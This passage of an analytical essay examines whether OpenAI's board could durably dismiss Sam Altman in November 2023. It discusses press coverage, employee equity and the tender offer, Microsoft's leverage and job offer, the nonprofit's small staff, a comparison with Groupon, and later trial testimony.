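The board's power, if it was real, could also hurt the company's investors. Anthony Casey, the Chicago law professor, came closest to saying so. In the VentureBeat article he compared OpenAI with other businesses owned by nonprofits, the best known of which is the Hershey Trust's. Those were easy cases, he said, because the nonprofit owned the whole business and had no minority shareholders to object. (Hershey the chocolate maker is in fact a listed company with outside shareholders, so it is more like OpenAI than this suggests.) At OpenAI, Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the aims of the nonprofit that controlled the company.

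Casey said that under the default rules managers would have to put profit first, up to the cap, although courts would give them broad discretion. A contract could change that. Microsoft might have told OpenAI that it owed Microsoft no duties, but Casey doubted it: "That just doesn't sound like the way Microsoft would negotiate."

OpenAI's website answered Casey's question fairly well. Its structure page put the mission ahead of investors and stated that Microsoft had accepted OpenAI's request to leave AGI technologies and governance to the nonprofit. Microsoft had apparently negotiated that way, at least in part. Casey was still right to wonder about the details, which OpenAI had not published.

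He had identified the conflict that mattered to investors, but he expected it to arise over profits or AGI. A dismissal could cost Microsoft just as much without raising any of the legal questions he discussed. The directors would need only four votes, and would not have to declare AGI, cancel a payout or choose the mission over profit.

At least one investor took the opposite side. In the days before the dismissal, The Information reported that Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, was defending its complex structure.

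Gizmodo was less concerned about investors than about everyone else. Its article, also from just before the dismissal, mocked the idea that six people, mostly from business, would decide when OpenAI had built AGI. It dwelt on several directors' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. OpenAI had told VentureBeat that none of its directors were effective altruists, but Gizmodo was unconvinced. The article's concern about who sat on the board assumed that the board had real power. But it named Altman first among the directors and never considered whether the others might turn against him.

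### Altman's own power, and the reaction to his June remark

The remaining possibility was that the board's power wasn't real because Altman was in charge. Many people described him as if he were. Fast Company wrote that he might be "among the most powerful people in the world", and Robison called him the world's "unofficial A.I. kingpin". Emily Chang was reacting to the same impression when she asked him in June why people should trust him.

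None of them argued that the board could not remove Altman, and it is hard to find anyone who did before November. Reporters had evidence for both sides that summer. Two of the other five directors worked under Altman, and he had a vote of his own, but he held no super-voting shares and the bylaws let the board dismiss any officer.

Altman's remark on 22 June that the board could fire him gave reporters their best opportunity to ask whether the power was real, and they did not take it. Under its headline, Fast Company added a sceptical aside, "Good luck with that", mocking the idea in the preceding sentence of giving all people control of AI in the near future. After November the aside could easily be misread as a prediction that the board would fail. Fast Company did not comment on Altman's sentence about the board, and its headline used the other half of his answer, "You should not trust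 Sam Altman".

None of the coverage by Fast Company, Robison or Bloomberg itself explained how many votes it would take to dismiss Altman, who had those votes, who would replace him, or whether the staff and Microsoft would accept the decision. Chang could have asked him on stage, though such interviews move quickly and his answer had sounded complete.

Part of the explanation may be that the remark was so ordinary. Most boards can fire their chief executives, so a business reporter would not normally think it was news. The power was more unusual at OpenAI, where no shareholder could punish the directors for a bad decision, but a reporter had to know the structure well to see that. Altman's lack of equity made a better story because it was easier to explain and much stranger.

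The wider debate also mostly left out the board's power to remove the chief executive. Musk, Swisher, Marcus and Bove were concerned with Microsoft and profit, Nadella and Smith defended nonprofit control in general, and Casey, Fulton, Hickok and Gizmodo discussed AGI. Of these outlets and commentators, only Fast Company told readers about the removal power before the dismissal, and it did so by printing what Altman had said.

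The question of whether the board could really remove Altman seems to have been absent from the best-known exchanges about control, but people may have raised it elsewhere. A search for reactions to the June remark found very little from the time, but it could have missed some of the many longer pieces about OpenAI. MIT Technology Review published a critical investigation in 2020, and The Wall Street Journal, The Atlantic, Wired and New York magazine all ran long pieces on OpenAI or Altman in 2023. Specialists in nonprofit law or AI safety may also have discussed the board's power over Altman in places that general readers rarely saw.

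### A market on Altman's job

In September 2023 someone opened a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. It apparently tracked whether Altman would keep his job. The blogger Scott Alexander described it after the crisis in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023). The chart on his blog seemed to show the odds falling gradually from October, as if traders had sensed trouble, but he thought this was a display error. On Manifold itself the odds had stayed steady until they collapsed on the day of the dismissal.

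Alexander did not give the odds in his text, and a search for other forecasts from before the dismissal found none. The steady line suggests that traders had no warning of the dismissal, but it is much weaker evidence of what they thought of the board.

If the market had given Altman a 90% chance of staying, the other 10% could have been an 8% chance that he would resign and a 2% chance that the board would fire him, or the other way round. A trader who thought the directors had no real power over him might have bid the same as one who thought they could remove him immediately but were happy with him. Someone would have needed to ask a different question to separate those views: if the board voted to dismiss Altman, would he still be gone a month later?

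## Signs that a dismissal might not last

Whether a dismissal of Altman would last a month depended on people and businesses that OpenAI could not easily replace. An outsider in 2023 could learn a fair amount about them. OpenAI had announced that its staff held stakes in the company, journalists had covered its dependence on Microsoft, and anyone could read the charity's tax returns. These facts looked like warnings after the dismissal, but most would have seemed ordinary for a fast-growing start-up before it.

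### Staff with a sale coming

When OpenAI set up the capped-profit company in 2019, it wrote that employees would hold stakes in the new company. By October 2023, journalists were reporting on a planned tender offer at a valuation of about $86 billion. A reader of the business press could therefore have known that many employees held valuable stakes in OpenAI and would soon have a chance to sell part of them.

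A stake in a private company is worth only what somebody will pay for it, and buyers can often back out until a sale closes. A dismissal that worried buyers would therefore cost employees money, even if it served the charity's mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a company's future profits. Like shareholders, they want the company's value to rise, but they can also cripple it by leaving. OpenAI had kept investors from having votes on its board, but it had given its employees the same financial motives as investors.

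The sale of employees' stakes was in doubt almost as soon as Altman was removed in November 2023. According to *Amoral Drift*, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy the stakes and were considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. On Monday 20 November, staff sent the board a letter accusing the directors of jeopardising the mission and threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signatures that day from about 700 employees. By the evening, Confino reported more than 700 out of roughly 750, and the final count was about 745 out of 770, or 97%.

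Money is not the only explanation for that figure. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting for the dismissal. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that he had not been concerned about losing his equity that weekend. At the trial in 2026, he testified that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). By then he put his stake at about $7 billion (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026), so a sceptic might not believe him. But employees could have wanted the company to survive the week whether they cared only about the mission or only about the sale.

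### One employee's choice

Suppose an employee called Dana holds units that will bring her $2 million in the tender offer. Dana and her numbers are invented. If she stays and OpenAI survives, she collects the money, but if it collapses, the buyers withdraw and her units are worth nothing. For simplicity, the chance of collapse equals the share of her colleagues who leave, so if 10% leave and she stays, she has a 90% chance of getting her money. Microsoft has offered her a job with new stock worth $1 million, but if she takes it, she misses the sale.

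| Colleagues who leave | Expected value of staying | Value of following Altman | Dana's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.8 million | $1 million | Stay |
| 40% | $1.2 million | $1 million | Stay |
| 50% | $1 million | $1 million | No difference |
| 60% | $0.8 million | $1 million | Follow Altman |
| 90% | $0.2 million | $1 million | Follow Altman |

Dana prefers Microsoft once more than half of her colleagues go, although her opinion of Altman and the board is the same in every row. A colleague with the same job offer but only $1.25 million in units would switch sooner, once more than 20% had left. Each such departure brings Dana closer to the point where she would leave too, so a few early resignations can set off many more.

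The job offer makes a large difference. If Dana's best alternative were a job elsewhere worth $400,000 to her, she would stay until 80% of her colleagues had gone.

She can also sign a letter threatening to leave, which means giving up much less than leaving would. Suppose she expects 60% of her colleagues to go, which makes Microsoft's $1 million her best option. If the letter has a 70% chance of making the directors give in, after which everyone stays and the sale goes ahead, her expected payoff rises to $1.7 million. Her own signature hardly changes the odds, but she also loses almost nothing by signing once hundreds of others have. This may help explain why 97% of the staff signed, probably a much higher share than would have moved to Microsoft. The directors could not tell how many were bluffing without waiting to see who left.

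The example leaves out loyalty, anger at the board and pressure from colleagues, all of which could have lowered the tipping point. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

### Microsoft's servers and Microsoft's jobs

OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft was the most visible weakness. Musk had warned on television in May 2023 that Microsoft could cut OpenAI off, and Microsoft's investment of about $13 billion was common knowledge. It was less clear how much of that money OpenAI had received. Two days after the dismissal, *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return* (Mollman, 2023) pointed out that "committed and delivered are two different things" and that OpenAI might not be able to carry on without Microsoft's support. *Amoral Drift* records Altman telling an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft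 cut it off from its servers. He may have said this only after the dismissal, but anyone who had heard Musk's warning could have reached the same conclusion.

There is no sign that Microsoft withheld money or computing power in November to make the board reverse the dismissal, though that was the obvious way to do it. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Bloomberg that he planned to keep working with OpenAI but wanted changes to its governance. Late on Sunday he hired Altman and Brockman, and on Monday he said that Microsoft would welcome anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI.

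Microsoft's job offer was probably more effective than shutting down OpenAI's servers, which would have interrupted Microsoft's own products and angered the engineers it hoped to hire. The offer cost little until people accepted it, and it made the staff's threat to leave believable. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's models, so staff who moved there could have continued much of their work. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter".

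An outsider could have foreseen that Microsoft might offer jobs to OpenAI's whole staff, but nobody seems to have predicted it. In May 2023 Musk had listed Microsoft's rights to the software and the model weights, and Microsoft could obviously afford 770 salaries. But Musk had imagined Microsoft taking something away from OpenAI, not hiring its employees.

The other investors had less leverage. Fortune (2023) explained that they had bought their shares through tender offers. One of them said anonymously that nobody had told them about the dismissal in advance. Nevertheless, by Sunday Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and others were working with Microsoft to bring Altman back and replace the board, according to Mollman, and they were already considering possible directors, including Bret Taylor. None of them had a vote on either matter, but Thrive had some influence over the staff because it was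 leading the purchase of their stakes.

### Altman's connections

Anyone who followed the news in 2023 could see that Altman represented OpenAI almost everywhere, while the outside directors were much less visible. He had toured the world, testified to the Senate and met the president. On 6 November he appeared on stage with Nadella at OpenAI's first developer conference, and in the week of his dismissal he spoke at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco.

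Investors and partners who have dealt mainly with one executive cannot easily judge a successor, and they may trust the executive they know more than the board that fired him. He can also call them directly. Mollman reports that by the Sunday, Altman had told investors he would want a new board and a new governance structure if he returned. The directors were therefore negotiating with a former employee whose terms their own investors already knew and largely supported.

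The board had also done little to win over Microsoft, the most important of those investors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the dismissal a minute before the public did, and told Bloomberg the following Monday that "surprises are bad."

Altman also kept his connections inside OpenAI. Evidence at the 2026 trial included messages he exchanged during those days with Mira Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace him. He asked her whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad". An outsider in 2023 could fairly have guessed that a founder's senior colleagues would keep talking to him, but could not have known how close Altman would stay to his replacement.

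### A charity with almost nobody on its payroll

The OpenAI nonprofit's tax returns showed how much of its work and money had moved into the company. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, an online collection of the figures, lists expenses of $51.5 million for 2018, the last full year before the capped-profit company. In 2021 the nonprofit spent $1.4 million and took in $11,728. It reported 11 employees for 2020, and Intellispect, a website that compiles such data, lists six for 2021.

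The 2021 tax return was the latest that outsiders could have used. OpenAI filed it, with the schedule *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), on 15 November 2022, a year and two days before the dismissal. The next return, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, showed that the number of employees had fallen to two, but it became public too late to serve as a warning.

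At the end of 2021 the charity had net assets of $19.9 million. Sutskever, its research director, received $278,609 that year from related organisations and nothing from the charity. At that salary, $19.9 million would have paid about 71 people for a year, and by November 2023 the company had 770 employees. The charity was also entitled to profits above the caps, which might eventually have been worth a great deal but could not have paid salaries at the time.

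Because the charity controlled the company, the directors could in principle also have spent the company's money, for example by ordering it to offer bonuses to employees who stayed. But they would have needed the company's executives, lawyers and accountants to carry out the order, and almost everyone at the company signed the letter. Even the charity's secretary and treasurer, Chris Clark, received $310,600 from related organisations in 2021 and only $50,000 from the charity.

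This weakness showed within two days of the dismissal. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that he was optimistic about bringing Altman back. Kwon, Murati and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, were soon pressing for a new board. The directors had no staff of their own to answer employees' questions or make their case to the press. The charity's return for 2023 lists total pay of $3,720 for Emmett Shear, the board's second interim chief executive.

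### No plan for the day after

OpenAI had described in some detail how its board could affect investors. But it did not say in its main publications who would take over if the board dismissed Altman, or what the board would tell people about its reasons.

The lack of a published succession plan was a very weak sign on its own, because private companies rarely publish such plans and a board may have a good unpublished one. OpenAI had more reason than most to explain itself, since it had told the public that its directors acted for humanity. When directors do not give reasons for a dismissal, employees have to choose between people based on what they already know, and OpenAI's staff knew Altman far better than they knew D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner. Levine observed in his Bloomberg column *OpenAI* (21 November 2023) that a nonprofit's staff do the work while "the board just goes to occasional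 meetings".

The directors named Murati as interim chief executive in their notice and wrote that they anticipated a "seamless transition". Within two days she was trying to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board replaced her with Shear, the third chief executive in four days. The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples, and a company memo that Axios obtained soon afterwards ruled out "malfeasance". By Monday the staff still did not know what Altman had done wrong.

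### How the board gave way

Brockman, the research director Jakub Pachocki and two other senior researchers resigned within hours of the dismissal. On Saturday the board agreed in principle to step down and let Altman return, but it missed the deadline for doing so. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator.

Meanwhile, the directors were looking for alternatives. Nat Friedman, former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI reportedly turned down offers to run OpenAI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, declined to discuss a deal that could have merged the two companies. Shear accepted the job, dozens of employees announced they were leaving, and the letter followed on Monday.

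By then the directors had little leverage apart from their legal power, but nobody could reinstate Altman without their votes, and they got some concessions in return. D'Angelo stayed on the new board, alongside Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman agreed to let the law firm WilmerHale investigate his conduct. WilmerHale found in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

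California Insider reports from the 2026 trial that Altman's conditions for returning also included vetting the new board with Nadella's approval. For a few days, Nadella apparently had a say in who OpenAI's directors would be, although his company, Microsoft, had no vote on them.

### A founder who stayed fired

Several of these signs were also present at companies where a dismissal lasted, such as Groupon, which sells discount vouchers online. Its employees held shares. Its co-founder and chief executive, Andrew Mason, was its public face, and it had no permanent successor ready when the board dismissed him in February 2013. Mason never came back. The chairman, Eric Lefkofsky, another co-founder, served as interim chief executive with a fellow director and later took the job permanently.

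A founder's fame and the lack of a ready successor were therefore poor predictors of whether a dismissal would last. Employee equity was not much better by itself. Groupon's shares had lost more than three-quarters of their value since its 2011 listing, so its employees had a financial reason to welcome a new chief executive. OpenAI's valuation had roughly tripled in a year under Altman, so staff with equity had a financial reason to want him back.

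Groupon's employees could also see, largely from the share price, why their chief executive might lose his job. OpenAI's directors were dismissing one who, as far as most people could tell, was doing brilliantly. And no competitor was going to hire all of Groupon's more than 10,000 employees.

Unlike Groupon, OpenAI in October 2023 had a small staff who were hard to replace, a share sale weeks away, and an investor with rights to its models and enough money to employ everyone. These differences were an outsider's best guide to whether a dismissal would last. They justified serious doubt, but little more, because nobody outside knew what evidence the directors had against Altman or how well they would prepare.

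### Bound to fail, or badly done?

Many people concluded after the crisis that the board had never had a real chance. In a column on the Monday, which Fortune quoted, Levine wrote that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, but that the investors "have the money". The directors could control OpenAI's legal entities forever, but there would be little point if everyone had left to join Altman at Microsoft. Toby Ord made the same point, saying that the board could not fire Altman. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called the nonprofit "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Katharina Pistor, a Columbia law professor who studies how law creates wealth, argued in *In AI, capital wins again* (2023) that a small nonprofit with a few well-meaning directors "never stood a chance" if states cannot protect their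 citizens from capital.

This goes too far as a general rule about nonprofits and money. Felix Salmon of Axios, whom Fortune also quoted, pointed out that Patagonia and Novo Nordisk have moneymaking businesses that help fund nonprofits. He thought OpenAI was different because its charity and its company had different goals.

Levine explained that OpenAI wanted to be first to build AGI, but only if it was safe, so it had to hire people talented and driven enough to get there first. Such people tend to be keener on building it than the mission allows, so the board has to restrain the employees it depends on. Its last resort is to let the company be destroyed. According to the staff's letter, the board had told OpenAI's leaders that this could be "consistent with the mission", and Sutskever said in his deposition that Toner had put it even more directly. Levine agreed with the principle but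 doubted that it would work, because competitors would "gleefully hire the staff". A board that destroyed OpenAI would have been left with an empty charity while its former researchers built the same systems elsewhere.

That is the best argument that the structure was bound to fail, because it does not depend on any mistake the directors made. But it applies to a fight between the board and nearly the whole staff. The directors might have avoided that fight by keeping much of the staff on their side, and there is good evidence that they handled this badly.

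Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, Bloomberg Government reports. He had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo with screenshots, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Yet in his 2025 deposition he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Toner said in video testimony that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour. Although the directors had dozens of pages of material, they gave the public one sentence about candour. A pattern is hard to explain in a press release, which is a reason to prepare the explanation early.

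Secrecy explains part of this. Sutskever said he had not shown Altman the memo because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". If Sutskever was right, the directors could not safely have consulted Microsoft, the investors or many of the executives before the vote. The structure was partly responsible for the need for surprise, which came from Altman's influence and his seat on the board. But the directors could have kept their plans secret and still written a fuller statement to release on Friday, or called Nadella an hour before the announcement instead of a minute.

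It is less certain that a better explanation would have worked. Murati and Sutskever already knew much of what the board knew, and had supplied most of the evidence against Altman. In recorded testimony from 2026, Murati said that Altman had told one person one thing "and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Yet by Monday both she and Sutskever had signed the letter demanding his return. The same evidence seems unlikely to have persuaded most of their colleagues to do without him.

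But Murati and Sutskever signed the letter only after the resignations, Microsoft's offer and Shear's appointment, when the company seemed about to collapse. On Friday, Murati had agreed to replace Altman, and Sutskever was still defending the decision to the staff. Dana, in the example, stays as long as she expects most of her colleagues to stay. If Murati and Sutskever had spoken to the staff that afternoon, with specific examples and a promise to protect the share sale, fewer people might have expected an exodus, and the early departures might not have led to more.

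Pistor's verdict is therefore too strong, though she was right that the odds were poor. Even a well-prepared board would have faced Microsoft's offer, nervous buyers and a popular chief executive who wanted his job back. It might have kept Altman out, but it would probably have lost a good part of the staff and perhaps the $86 billion sale. The directors who fired him do not seem to have decided beforehand whether they would accept those losses.
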